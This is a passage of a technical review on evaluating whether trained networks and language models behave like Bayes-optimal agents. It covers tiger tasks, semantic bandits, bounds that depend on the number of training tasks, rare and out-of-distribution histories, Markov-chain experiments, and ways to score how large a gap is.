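In the tiger tasks, the agent can listen, for a reward of −1, or open a door, for a reward of 10 if it finds treasure and −100 if it finds the tiger. Opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure the treasure is behind it. The moving tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step. If it can move after the last sound but before the door opens, the agent can be no more than 87% sure, even after an endless run of agreeing sounds at 80% accuracy. Listening at every step is then optimal, and its discounted return over 30 to 40 steps is between −15.7 and −17.4. The predictive agents scored −15.9 in a transfer test on this version, which the paper calls near-optimal. Because this score is in the range for always listening, it suggests that an agent could be optimal in the moving-tiger tasks without tracking the tiger.

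Kuo and colleagues also repeated the two-way translation test from the previous section, which checks whether the network's states can be translated into the Bayesian agent's beliefs and vice versa. In many tasks, the reward-only and predictive agents both earned near-optimal returns, but only the predictive agents' summaries came close to matching in both directions. The reward-only agents again failed mainly in the translation from beliefs to network states. Training the summary on reward as well as prediction brought no consistent improvement, which points to prediction as the cause of the closer match. Even in the predictive agents, the match held for the compact summary but not for the larger recurrent layer that feeds it.

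A newer comparison again shows why an agent's actions and returns can give different impressions of how close it is to optimal. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a transformer under one training condition put 79.7% of its probability on the actions that an exact Bayesian solution identified as optimal. Its regret was only 0.011 in that task's units. If both figures average over the same histories, a suboptimal choice lost about 0.05 on average, so most of its mistakes were between options of similar value.

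### When lever names mislead

A language model also reads the names of its options, and names may suggest which option is best. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models ten pulls on a set of levers, each with a fixed reward of 75, 50 or 25. Some levers had random strings as names, and others had informative names such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward". The misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst levers.

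The paper reports oracle regret, scaled so that always pulling the worst lever scores 1. An agent that tries each lever once and then stays with the best one scores 0.15. A Bayes-optimal agent that knew the payoffs were 75, 50 and 25, but not which lever had which, would average 0.075.

With random names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 or 0.16, while OLMo-3.1 32B had between 0.29 and 0.47. Helpful rank names lowered regret for Qwen and OLMo to between 0 and 0.04, and misleading ones raised it to between 0.71 and 1.00. Gemini's regret was at most 0.27 with misleading rank names but rose to 0.56 with misleading clothing names. The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because the researchers limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of thinking and let Gemini think freely. Each condition had only ten runs.

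This could be either a failure to update or correct updating from a different prior. An agent that trusts the levers' names pulls "Highest Reward", receives 25, and has no reason to think that 25 is low. Since it never tries the other levers, it never sees evidence against the names.

An agent that never explores in ten pulls can be Bayes-optimal, but only if it is more than 90% sure that the levers' names are correct. Suppose the names are either correct, with probability q, or swapped. After the first pull, nine remain. Testing the lever called "Lowest Reward" reduces the reward by 50 if the names are correct, and raises it by 50 on each of the nine pulls if they are swapped. The test is therefore worthwhile when 9(1 − q) > q, which means q is below 0.9.

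The researchers also tried a prompt warning that names may be misleading, and another that added an instruction to explore. The table shows regret when the rank names were misleading.

| Model and scenario | No warning | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, levers | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, farm fields | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, clothing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, levers | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
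| OLMo, farm fields | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, clothing | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

With the instruction, the models tried all three levers in nearly every run, and their regret fell close to 0.15, the regret from trying each lever once. They could evidently use the rewards once they had seen them. Most of the original loss was therefore sampling loss, as Guiomar and colleagues define it, and the result fits the idea that the models trusted the names too much better than the idea that they couldn't learn from rewards.

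Other results are harder to attribute. When Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, making them all negative, Qwen's regret with misleading rank names in the lever scenario fell from 0.79 to 0.17. The subtraction doesn't change which lever is best, but a prior favouring positive rewards could explain the drop, because a reward of −75 from a lever called "Highest Reward" would be surprising. OLMo often stuck to one lever even when the names were random strings, which a prior favouring small rewards could explain. Some prior can explain almost any pattern of exploration after the fact, so a fair test would fix the prior in advance, for example by stating in the prompt how often the names are accurate, and then compute the optimal policy for it.

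### How many training tasks are enough?

The trained agents above could practise on as many fresh tasks as their designers wanted. With a limited set of training tasks, even a perfect learner has only an estimate of the task distribution. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, bound the resulting Bayes-optimal regret. Their method estimates the task distribution from n sampled tasks and then uses the optimal policy for the estimate. The argument has two steps:

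1. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and C, no policy's expected total cost over T steps can differ by more than CT‖f − f̂‖ between the true distribution f and the estimate f̂. Here ‖f − f̂‖ is the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities.
2. The estimate can make the chosen policy look too good by at most this amount, and the truly optimal policy look too bad by at most the same amount. The regret is therefore at most 2CT‖f − f̂‖.

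This bound can be very loose. In the earlier two-pull task with a safe lever, an agent with a Beta(2, 2) prior had a regret of 0.0083 when the true prior was uniform. The integral of the absolute difference between those priors is 0.385, so the bound is 2 × 1 × 2 × 0.385 = 1.54, about 185 times the actual regret. It is also more than an agent told the payoffs could earn on average.

The rest of the theorem bounds the error of the estimate. The method places a small bell curve on each sampled task and averages them. If the true density is smooth enough that nearby tasks have similar probability, then with probability at least 1 − 1/n the regret is at most a constant times

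(ln n / n)^(1/(2 + d))

where d is the number of parameters that describe a task. Halving the bound takes at least 8 times as many tasks when d = 1, and at least 4,096 times as many when d = 10. The constant also depends on d. The theorem assumes that the agent plays optimally for the estimated distribution, so it doesn't cover failures of training.

Many task sets have fewer effective dimensions than their descriptions suggest. For tasks that lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions, Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound, which replaces d in the exponent with the subspace's dimension and adds a term for the error in finding the subspace. In their experiment, an agent searched for a goal on a semicircle, so one number specified each task. VariBAD, a method that trains an agent on a learned summary of the task, was already close to optimal on new goals after training on 40 tasks.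 With 20 or 30 tasks, adding simulated tasks drawn from the estimated distribution improved its return modestly. With 10, it failed on new goals with or without the simulated tasks.

In *MAMBA*, Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024) note the exponential dependence on dimension and prove a better bound for tasks that split into independent parts, such as a series of rooms that each have their own hidden goal. If the learner estimates each part separately, the exponent depends only on the dimension of one part, and the number of parts multiplies the bound. For five rooms with one unknown number each, halving the bound takes at least 8 times as many training tasks if the learner estimates each room separately, and at least 128 times as many if it treats the rooms as a single five-dimensional task.

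## On which inputs must the agreement hold?

Most of the gaps reported so far are averages over histories, weighted by how often each history comes up in the test. Such an average shows how well a network does on tasks like those it trained on, but it isn't enough to show that the network behaves like a Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent also has a definite response to rare histories, histories its own actions would never produce, and tasks its prior made very unlikely.

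### Rare histories

Suppose a network's mean KL divergence from the Bayes-optimal forecast is 0.001 bits. If P(h) is the probability of history h and D(h) is the divergence there, then

Σ P(h) D(h) = 0.001

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For a history with probability 0.01, this gives 0.01 × D(h) ≤ 0.001, so D(h) can be as large as 0.1 bits if the network is perfect on every other history. By Pinsker's inequality, forecasts 0.1 bits apart can differ by up to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 points for forecasts 0.001 bits apart.

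If the mean divergence is ε, the divergence at a history of probability p is at most ε/p. The same bound applies to the average divergence over any group of histories with total probability p. Histories with a divergence of c or more therefore have a total probability of at most ε/c. For example, if the mean is 0.001 bits, at most 1% of test histories can have a divergence of 0.1 bits or more.

The bound is useless for a single long history. A coin with a uniformly drawn bias produces twenty strictly alternating tosses, starting with heads, about once in 3.9 million sequences. Laplace's rule then gives heads a probability of ½ on the next toss. A network that treated the alternation as a pattern and gave heads a probability of 0.99 would be 2.3 bits from the optimum at that history, but this would add only 0.0000006 bits to its mean divergence on the twenty-first toss. Training would barely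 correct the error, because the training loss also weights histories by their probability. An evaluator who cares about a particular kind of history therefore has to select such histories and measure the divergence on them separately.

### Histories the agent never reaches

An agent's own choices determine how often each history comes up, and many histories never do. In the version of the two-pull task where the safe lever gives a reward of 0.6, pulling it twice is optimal. An agent that does this has zero regret but never sees the unknown lever win or lose.

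Suppose an experimenter makes the first pull for the agent, on the unknown lever, and the pull wins. The lever's estimated chance of winning rises to 2/3, so a Bayesian agent would pull it again. An agent that pulls the safe lever earns 0.067 less on average, but its regret in the ordinary test is still zero.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows how much regret does constrain. Suppose an agent bets on one of two outcomes, which have probabilities ½ + m and ½ − m, and makes the worse bet with probability w. Its success rate then falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction

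w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

If this shortfall is 1%, the agent makes the worse bet 1.1% of the time when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but about a quarter of the time when they are 0.51 and 0.49. Regret doesn't limit how often the agent would make the worse bet in cases the test never offers.

An evaluator can check agreement on more inputs by starting the agent from chosen histories or by testing it on many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers an environment's transition probabilities using only an agent's choices across many goals, an inference that low regret on one task would not support. The recovered probabilities are more accurate when the agent has low average regret on longer goals.

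### Early, late and ambiguous histories

Agreement late in a sequence says little about which prior a network has learned, because by then many priors lead to nearly the same forecast. For the uniform and Beta(½, ½) coin priors compared earlier, the two forecasts after h heads in n tosses differ by

(n/2 − h)/((n + 1)(n + 2))

After n tosses, the two priors' predictions never differ by much more than 1/(2n), and the divergence between them shrinks roughly as 1/n². It is 0.0174 nats after one head but only about 0.000009 nats after 70 heads in 100 tosses. At that point, a network with either prior could match Laplace's rule very closely.

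Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a similar result for a much wider class of tasks. They bound the average distance between the true task and the tasks with high posterior probability after T observations. The prior contributes a term proportional to ln(1/π)/T, where π is the prior density at the true task. A task that is unlikely under the prior therefore takes more observations to identify, but the prior matters less as T grows. If the prior density at the true task is zero, the error may never vanish.

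Feder and Urbanke measured how much a network's learned prior affects its loss. They trained one transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly drawn biases, then tested both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors. The networks had clearly learned different priors, but the difference was only about 1% of the total loss of roughly 185 bits.

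A good test uses the histories on which the Bayesian predictor and its plausible alternatives disagree most, and these are not always the earliest. After one head, a Bayesian predictor with the 0.2-or-0.8 prior gives a 0.68 probability of heads on the next toss, and Laplace's rule gives 0.667. After 11 heads and 10 tails, the Bayesian predictor has the same posterior over the two coins as after one head, so it gives 0.68 again, but Laplace's rule now gives 0.522. The divergence between the two forecasts is 0.052 nats, more than a hundred times its value after one head. Only about one in 500 sequences from these coins has those counts after 21 tosses, so an average over all histories gives this disagreement very little weight.

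### Two questions about unfamiliar inputs

A network trained only on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 cannot both predict a coin of bias 0.4 well and match the Bayesian predictor that uses its training prior. That Bayesian predictor soon assigns almost all its probability to a bias of 0.2, and from then on it loses 0.151 bits per toss more than someone who knows the true bias. For a predictor that tracked the frequency of heads, this extra loss per toss would eventually fall to almost zero.

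When Feder and Urbanke ran this test, the network's excess loss after 256 tosses was 0.130 bits, so it reproduced most of the Bayesian predictor's mistake but not all of it. For a coin of bias 0.2, 40% heads in 256 tosses is eight standard deviations above the mean, so the network's 1.28 million training sequences almost certainly included nothing similar. The network trained on uniformly drawn biases, which included values near 0.4, matched its own Bayesian predictor to within 0.00001 bits on the same test.

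Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) found a larger departure in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*. They trained a network on simulated reaction times to estimate the posterior over the simulator's parameters, and compared it with Markov chain Monte Carlo on the same model. The two posteriors were nearly the same for data that fitted the simulator, but differed considerably once the data included occasional slow responses from mind wandering, which the simulator left out. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that a Monte Carlo sampler that converges gives the posterior for the assumed model even when that model is wrong, whereas a network's estimate can depart from that posterior. Theory gives little guarantee against this, since the error bound in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) does not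 control errors outside the simulator's range.

A network can also predict new tasks better by departing from its training prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a fixed set of regression tasks, each defined by eight hidden numbers. The Bayesian predictor with the training prior assigns probability only to the tasks in that set. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like this predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression, which is Bayes-optimal when the hidden numbers are drawn from a normal distribution. Past a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, additional training on the same tasks brought them closer to ridge regression. They then predicted new tasks much better than the Bayesian predictor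 with the training prior, though their training loss was slightly higher.

Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift with a different method. They let a transformer extend a sequence by sampling from its own forecasts, fitted a regression to the result, and repeated this many times to estimate the transformer's implied posterior. As the number of training tasks grew, this posterior moved from that of the fixed-set predictor towards that of the predictor that allows any task. But when a transformer trained on eight tasks received data from an unfamiliar task, its implied posterior matched neither. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know whether the transformer followed some third rule or the conditions that the method relies on failed.

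Some departures from Bayes-optimal behaviour are systematic. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer came close to the exact Bayesian estimator at its training length. At other lengths, its results fitted a "tempered" posterior, which raises the probability of the data to a power α before combining it with the prior. With α = ½, a coin predictor with a uniform prior would treat 8 heads in 10 tosses as 4 heads in 5, and give the next toss a 0.714 probability of heads instead of 0.75.

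Studies also differ in what they count as unfamiliar. The transformers in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) extended approximate Bayesian inference to new contexts with the same causal structure as those in training, but Dalal and colleagues found that relabelling the symbols in every episode was enough to prevent recognition of rotations. When Genewein and colleagues tested networks on longer sequences, the prior changed along with the length, so the growing gap from Bayes-optimal behaviour could not be attributed to either change alone.

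### Sources with shared structure

Feder and Urbanke designed their main experiments so that they could calculate the training-prior Bayesian forecast on unfamiliar sequences too. The sources are Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. A transition table gives the probabilities, with one row for each current token. Every sequence has a new table, but the rows are related in ways that a network can learn:

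- **Known pairs.** Each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values follow independent chains. A predictor that uses this needs to learn two 8-by-8 tables instead of one 64-by-64 table.
- **Hidden pairs.** There are 16 tokens, which stand for pairs of one value from 1 to 2 and another from 1 to 8. A random code assigns tokens to pairs, and it changes with every sequence.
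- **Shared base.** Every row for the 64 tokens is a randomly reshaped version of one unknown frequency distribution, so what follows one token gives clues about what follows another.
- **Uniform base.** This control has no unknown frequency distribution for the rows to share.
- **Mixture.** Each sequence comes from one of the three 64-token families, and the predictor isn't told which.

The reference predictor, "informed Bayes", is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training prior. For hidden pairs, it averages over all 259,459,200 codes that differ in substance.

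The table shows results for hidden pairs after 1,024 tokens, with both training runs where there are two. Regret here means oracle regret.

| Predictor | Training sequences (millions) | Regret (bits) | Gap to Bayes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Bayes | – | 0.0378 | 0 |
| Structure-blind Bayes | – | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Two layers | 6.4 | 0.143, 0.134 | 0.105, 0.096 |
| Two layers | 25.6 | 0.128, 0.120 | 0.091, 0.082 |
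| Four layers | 6.4 | 0.109, 0.075 | 0.071, 0.037 |
| Four layers | 25.6 | 0.107, 0.056 | 0.069, 0.019 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 | 0.040, 0.040 | 0.0024, 0.0018 |

Structure-blind Bayes treats the 16 tokens as states of a Markov chain with unrelated rows. The two-layer networks did about as well as this predictor or slightly worse, so their final loss is not evidence that they had learned the pairs. The eight-layer networks must have used the pairs in some form, because their regret was about a third of the structure-blind predictor's.

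Depth alone may not explain the improvement. The deeper networks were also wider, and the eight-layer ones had about 48 times as many weights as the two-layer ones. Training the two-layer networks four times as long reduced their regret by only about 0.014 bits. Chance also mattered, since two four-layer networks given the same amount of training ended with gaps of 0.069 and 0.019 bits.

The gaps at the end of the sequence also understate the earlier ones. After 256 tokens, the eight-layer networks were 0.025 and 0.022 bits from informed Bayes, roughly ten times as far as at the end. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this is the hardest part of the sequence because the evidence has narrowed down the possible codes, but not yet to one. At the start, the forecast depends mostly on the prior, and near the end it is close to the observed frequencies.

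Known pairs show the same pattern. Two-layer networks had gaps of 0.004 to 0.009 bits after 1,024 tokens, but gaps of up to 0.124 bits after 32 tokens. Four layers reduced the largest gap to less than 0.05 bits. On the shared-base source, eight-layer networks stayed within 0.007 bits of informed Bayes at every length tested. On the mixture, four-layer networks had gaps of at most 0.0052 bits after four tokens, when the family was still uncertain.

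### Four further tests

Feder and Urbanke used informed Bayes to predict how the networks would respond in four further tests. The networks' weights stayed fixed, and informed Bayes kept its training prior. Two tests use sequences from outside the training family, while the other two stay inside it but pick out particular histories or abilities.

| Test | Inside the training family? | Quantity measured | Predicted (bits) | Network (bits) |
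|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | No | Regret after 1,024 tokens | 2.237 | 2.309 |
| Changed transition tables | No | Extra regret from two new tables, after 1,024 tokens | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Unseen contexts | Yes | Saving over a uniform forecast, after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Copying | Yes | Gain from using token order, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

**Permuted labels.** The first test takes a network trained on known pairs and randomly swaps the 64 labels, keeping the new labels fixed throughout the sequence. A predictor that still reads the labels with the old code sees two values that are no longer independent. If U and V are the values it reads from the current token, and U′ and V′ those it reads from the next, its regret approaches

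H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the first quantity once the second is known. This is the information lost by treating the two values separately, and it doesn't shrink however long the sequence runs.

The predicted 2.237 bits is the limit for an endless sequence. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits, so the network, at 2.309, was closer to it than the table suggests. Both predict badly, since a uniform forecast over the 64 tokens would have a regret of about 2.89 bits, and a predictor that learned the transitions between the permuted labels directly would eventually have almost none.

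Equal losses outside the training family don't guarantee equal forecasts, so Feder and Urbanke also measured the divergence between the two forecasts. After 1,024 tokens it was below 0.005 bits. Here too, the gap was much larger earlier in the sequence, at 0.072 bits after 32 tokens for the two-layer network and about 0.014 bits for four-layer ones.

**Changed transition tables.** In the second test, the sequence starts as an ordinary known-pairs source, but after 256 tokens one or both of the values switch to a new transition table without warning. Informed Bayes assumes that the tables never change, so it keeps averaging old evidence with new and adapts slowly. It treats the two values separately, so its divergence from the true probabilities is the sum of one part for each value, and two new tables should add exactly twice as much regret as one.

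The 0.345 bits in the table is twice the network's extra regret from one new table, so the match with 0.350 shows only that the network handles the two values separately and symmetrically. Many non-Bayesian predictors would pass the same test. The total regret with two new tables is better evidence, at 0.4164 bits for the network and 0.4171 for informed Bayes. The network adapted as slowly as a Bayesian predictor whose prior treats the tables as fixed.

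In these two tests, the networks reproduced the mistakes of Bayesian inference with the training prior, while the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained avoided such mistakes once the number of training tasks passed a threshold. The results probably differ because the mistaken forecast is harder to compute in the second case. For known pairs, it needs only counts for two small tables, whereas for regression with 32,768 training tasks, a network would have to store every task. Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers or width raised the threshold, which fits this explanation.

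**Unseen contexts.** The third test selects moments when the current token appears for the first time, so the predictor has no record of what follows it. On the shared-base source, informed Bayes can still use what followed other tokens. In the table's setting, this saves 0.799 bits compared with a uniform forecast, and the network saved 0.793. On the uniform-base source, what followed other tokens doesn't help, and the network's forecast was within about 0.0005 bits of uniform.

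A simple alternative predictor uses how often each token has appeared so far. For rows concentrated on very few tokens, it did 0.211 bits worse than informed Bayes after 64 tokens (standard error 0.049), while the network did 0.012 bits worse (standard error 0.011). Choosing the right histories can therefore distinguish the Bayesian explanation from a plausible alternative, even though only 57 of the 256 test sequences qualified here.

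When a token reappears, a predictor can copy by raising the probability of whatever followed it last time. This helps only if token order carries information. To measure the benefit, Feder and Urbanke trained matched pairs of networks on the shared-base source, one on normal sequences and the other on sequences with their tokens shuffled. They compared the difference in loss with the difference between informed Bayes and a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies.

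With strongly reshaped rows, order helped informed Bayes from the first prediction and the networks from the second. After 64 tokens, the gains were 0.262 and 0.263 bits, each with a standard error of about 0.03. When the rows were all identical, order carried no information and looking for it made predictions worse. The networks had learned when copying helps, but not exactly how cautious to be when it doesn't. After 32 tokens, the two runs lost 0.067 and 0.061 bits from looking for order, compared with 0.031 for informed Bayes.

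Feder and Urbanke limit their conclusions to artificial sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million weights. Some baselines had only one training run, and all the shared-base tests used the same steepness for the common frequency distribution. They also state that matching losses do not establish that a network computes a posterior. Both structured tests outside the training family used known pairs, the source on which even two-layer networks did well. These tests therefore do not show whether networks that have to discover hidden structure would also make the mistakes that informed Bayes makes.

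## What size of gap counts as small?

In Feder and Urbanke's hidden-pairs test, one eight-layer network ended 0.0024 bits per token from informed Bayes, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the network's training prior. That gap is small next to the 0.086 bits that ignoring the pairs would have added at that point, which is 36 times as much. But it is more than four times the 0.0005 bits by which knowing exactly which token stood for which pair would have reduced informed Bayes's loss. That reduction is so small because the sequence had almost revealed the pairings by then.

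A gap measured in bits or units of reward means little without something to compare it with. An evaluator can use a rival predictor's gap, the amount of data needed to detect the gap, the noise in the measurement, or the amount of data an ideal learner would need to do as well as the trained agent.

### Scoring against a rival

A rival predictor is a specified alternative to the Bayes-optimal one, ideally one that lacks a single ability. It gives a natural score:

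score = 1 − (network's gap to Bayes) ÷ (rival's gap to Bayes)

The Bayes-optimal predictor scores 1, a network that matches the rival scores 0, and a network that does worse than the rival has a negative score.

The table applies this to the hidden-pairs networks after 1,024 tokens, with both training runs in each cell. One rival is structure-blind Bayes, which ignores the pairs and has the gap of 0.086 bits. The other is a uniform forecast over the 16 tokens, with a gap of about 0.8 bits. (Someone who knew the transition table would still face about 3.17 bits of uncertainty per token, compared with 4 bits for a uniform forecast.)

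| Network | Training sequences (millions) | Score against structure-blind Bayes | Score against a uniform forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 | −0.22, −0.11 | 0.87, 0.88 |
| Two layers | 25.6 | −0.05, 0.05 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Four layers | 25.6 | 0.20, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.997, 0.998 |

The two-layer networks score about zero or less against structure-blind Bayes, but 0.87 or more against the uniform forecast. The uniform forecast is a weak baseline that inflates the score, because networks can improve on it by learning how often one token follows another, which structure-blind Bayes also learns.

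The score also depends on the comparison predictor when the task is predicting coin flips. The network that Mikulik and colleagues trained scores 0.998 against a predictor that always forecasts ½, but 0.94 against one that uses the Beta(½, ½) prior. A good comparison predictor therefore makes the best possible use of everything except the ability being tested, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

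The score also depends on which predictions it covers. When the rival is the two-layer network from the same run (trained on 6.4 million sequences), the first eight-layer network scores 0.98 on the last prediction. Over all 1,024 predictions it scores 0.91, because its total gap is 9.57 bits and the rival's is 108.38. Adding up the gaps before dividing is safer than averaging the scores of single predictions, because the rival's gap is sometimes zero, which leaves the score for that prediction undefined. For example, the uniform and Beta(½, ½) priors both forecast ½ after equal numbers of heads and tails.

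### The same score for reward

For an agent that acts, the score uses Bayes-optimal regret in place of the gap. A natural baseline is the best policy that ignores its observations. In the two-pull task where the safe lever gives a reward of 0.55, this policy always pulls the safe lever and has a regret of 0.0083.

Suppose an agent correctly tries the unknown lever first but makes the wrong second choice 5% of the time. A wrong choice lowers the expected reward by 0.117 after a win and 0.217 after a loss, or 0.167 on average, so the agent's regret is 0.05 × 0.167 = 0.0083. It earns more than 99% of the optimal reward but scores zero. If it made the mistake in only 1% of episodes, it would score 0.8. If the rival pulled a random lever each time, the agent with 5% mistakes would score 0.86.

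The uniform levers of Mikulik and colleagues leave more room for learning. An untrained network, which ignores the rewards, earned 0.109 less per pull than the reference, while the trained network earned 0.005 less, for a score of 0.95. A stronger baseline is an agent that uses the result of its first pull to choose one lever for all the remaining pulls. It earns about 11.6 over 20 pulls, compared with roughly 12.2 for the reference, so its regret is about 0.6. The trained network's regret is about 0.1, so its score against this baseline is about 0.83. The network still does much better than a simple rule, but by less than the first score suggests.

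### How much data would reveal the difference?

A gap can also be measured by how soon someone could notice it. Suppose a judge receives tokens from tasks drawn from the training prior and wants to know whether the Bayes-optimal predictor B or the network Q describes them better. The judge computes B(x | h)/Q(x | h) for each token x and multiplies these ratios to get the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the evidence for B. The expected logarithm at each step is the KL divergence, so the expected evidence is the sum of the divergences over all steps.

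The gap added up to 9.57 bits over the 1,024 predictions, so one sequence gives the judge expected evidence equivalent to odds of about 760 to 1. The gap was much larger early in the sequence than at the end, where it was 0.0024 bits per token. If it were 0.0024 bits throughout, the judge would need about 4,200 tokens to collect ten bits of evidence on average, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

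The coin network trained on uniformly distributed biases is much harder to tell apart from its Bayesian predictor. Its average divergence is 0.000012 bits per prediction, so ten bits of evidence would take about 830,000 predictions, or more than 3,000 sequences of 256. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation over one such sequence is at most 0.033. A judge guessing which predictor generated a sequence is right with probability at most ½ plus half the total variation, which here is less than 52%.

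These are expected amounts of evidence, and the actual amount varies. When two predictors are close, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is about twice its mean, if the ratio is measured in nats. If the expected evidence is 10 bits, the standard deviation is about 5.4 bits, and the evidence would favour the wrong predictor roughly one time in thirty.

Distinguishability can be measured without comparing the agent to a rival, and it suits questions such as whether a network could replace an exact Bayesian calculation over 256 tosses. It doesn't show whether the difference matters, because any steady gap above zero becomes easy to detect with enough data.

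### The noise floor

A gap can also be too small to measure. The two eight-layer networks had gaps of 0.0024 and 0.0018 bits, with standard errors of 0.00016 and 0.00010 bits over 3,840 test sequences, so both gaps are clearly above zero. On the shared-base source, with the most strongly reshaped rows in the test, one eight-layer network had a gap of 0.0016 bits after 1,024 tokens. Its standard error was 0.0013 bits, so the true gap could easily be zero. The useful result in such a case is an upper limit, here about 0.004 bits, which is the measured gap plus two standard errors.

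The reference predictor can also add errors. Feder and Urbanke had to approximate informed Bayes on longer shared-base sequences by sampling from the posterior. They reported an average only if their bound on the numerical error was below both 0.0033 bits and a quarter of the standard error from the choice of test sequences. The second condition prevents a large test set from making an inaccurate reference look precise.

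Variation between training runs can be much larger than these standard errors. The gaps of the two four-layer networks trained for longer differed by 0.050 bits, about 50 times the standard error of that difference. These two networks are the only data on how close this training procedure usually gets. Their mean gap is 0.044 bits, and the usual 95% interval extends 0.32 bits in each direction. That is too wide to be useful, so claims about an architecture need more runs.

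If a gap is larger than the noise, training the network for longer can help show where the gap comes from. Doubling the training of one eight-layer network from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Quadrupling the training of a two-layer network reduced its gap by only about a seventh. Feder and Urbanke interpret the eight-layer network's gap as unfinished training and the two-layer network's gap as a limit on what the smaller network can represent. This interpretation is plausible but not established, because so few training lengths were tested.

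### Efficiency, from the study of perception

Vision researchers have long compared people with an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the information in an image. Their standard measure is efficiency. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* credits Barlow with introducing this measure to vision research and explains that the comparison automatically accounts for how much information the image contains.

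The measure starts from d′, which describes how well an observer can tell two cases apart. It is the distance between the observer's average internal signals in the two cases, divided by the standard deviation of those signals. As *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* defines it,

efficiency = (observer's d′ ÷ ideal observer's d′)²

Squaring the ratio of the observer's d′ to the ideal d′ makes efficiency easy to interpret. An ideal observer's d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent observations, so an observer with half the ideal d′ does as well as an ideal observer with a quarter of the data. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* therefore treats efficiency as the fraction of the task-relevant information that an observer uses.

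For an unbiased observer choosing between two equally likely cases, d′ is twice the normal quantile of the proportion correct. If the ideal observer is right 84% of the time and a person 69%, their d′ values are about 2 and 1, and the person's efficiency, the squared ratio of the two, is about 25%. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and the ideal observer scores 1, the same person would score 1 − 15/34, or 0.56.

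By this measure, people can be far from optimal on tasks they do effortlessly. *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions* (1980) reports that people detect mirror symmetry among random dots with an efficiency of up to 50%. In *Efficiency of stereopsis in random-dot stereograms*, Harris and Parker tested how well people see a step in depth. Efficiency was about 20% with fewer than 30 dots but fell to 2% or less as the number of dots grew. Harris and Parker attribute almost all the loss to incomplete use of the available information, and very little to random variation within the observer.

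An observer with accurate beliefs can still have low efficiency, entirely because of how it chooses its answers. For example, an observer might know the exact posterior but choose each answer with a probability equal to the chance that the answer is right, like the players with κ = 1 in the button game. If the ideal d′ is 1, the ideal observer is right 69% of the time and this observer about 60%, so its efficiency is about 27%.

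Another version of the measure is easier to apply to sequence prediction. *Grouping in object recognition* divides the signal energy an ideal observer needs to reach a fixed success rate by the energy a person needs. For a predictor, the counterpart of energy is the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed loss.

Feder and Urbanke made this comparison for known pairs, though they didn't call it efficiency. For four kinds of transition table, they recorded the length at which each predictor's oracle regret first fell to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits. In six of the twelve cases, the two-layer network reached the target at the same tested length as informed Bayes. In the other six it needed one more step on their grid of lengths, or 18% to 20% more tokens (862 rather than 725 in one case). The network's efficiency was therefore between about 84% and 100%, within the resolution of the grid.

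These figures don't reflect the same network's gap of up to 0.124 bits after 32 tokens, because informed Bayes needed at least 64 tokens to reach even the easiest target.

### Which Bayes-optimal predictor?

To use any of these scales, the evaluator must know which prior to use. When every training sequence comes from a newly sampled task, the task distribution is the obvious choice. When training reuses a fixed set of tasks, the prior could be either uniform over that set or the broader distribution from which the designers drew it.

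The size of the gap can depend heavily on which predictor the agent is compared with. In the 2023 regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a transformer trained on more than a threshold number of tasks made predictions that differed clearly from those of the optimal predictor for the fixed set of training tasks, but were almost the same as those of ridge regression, the optimal predictor for the broader task distribution.

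A simple explanation would be that the network stores the training tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the fixed-set prior with a small bell curve and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still predicted new tasks better than this blurred predictor. They also trained a smaller network for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and its threshold did not change. With few tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, while with many tasks it kept getting closer.

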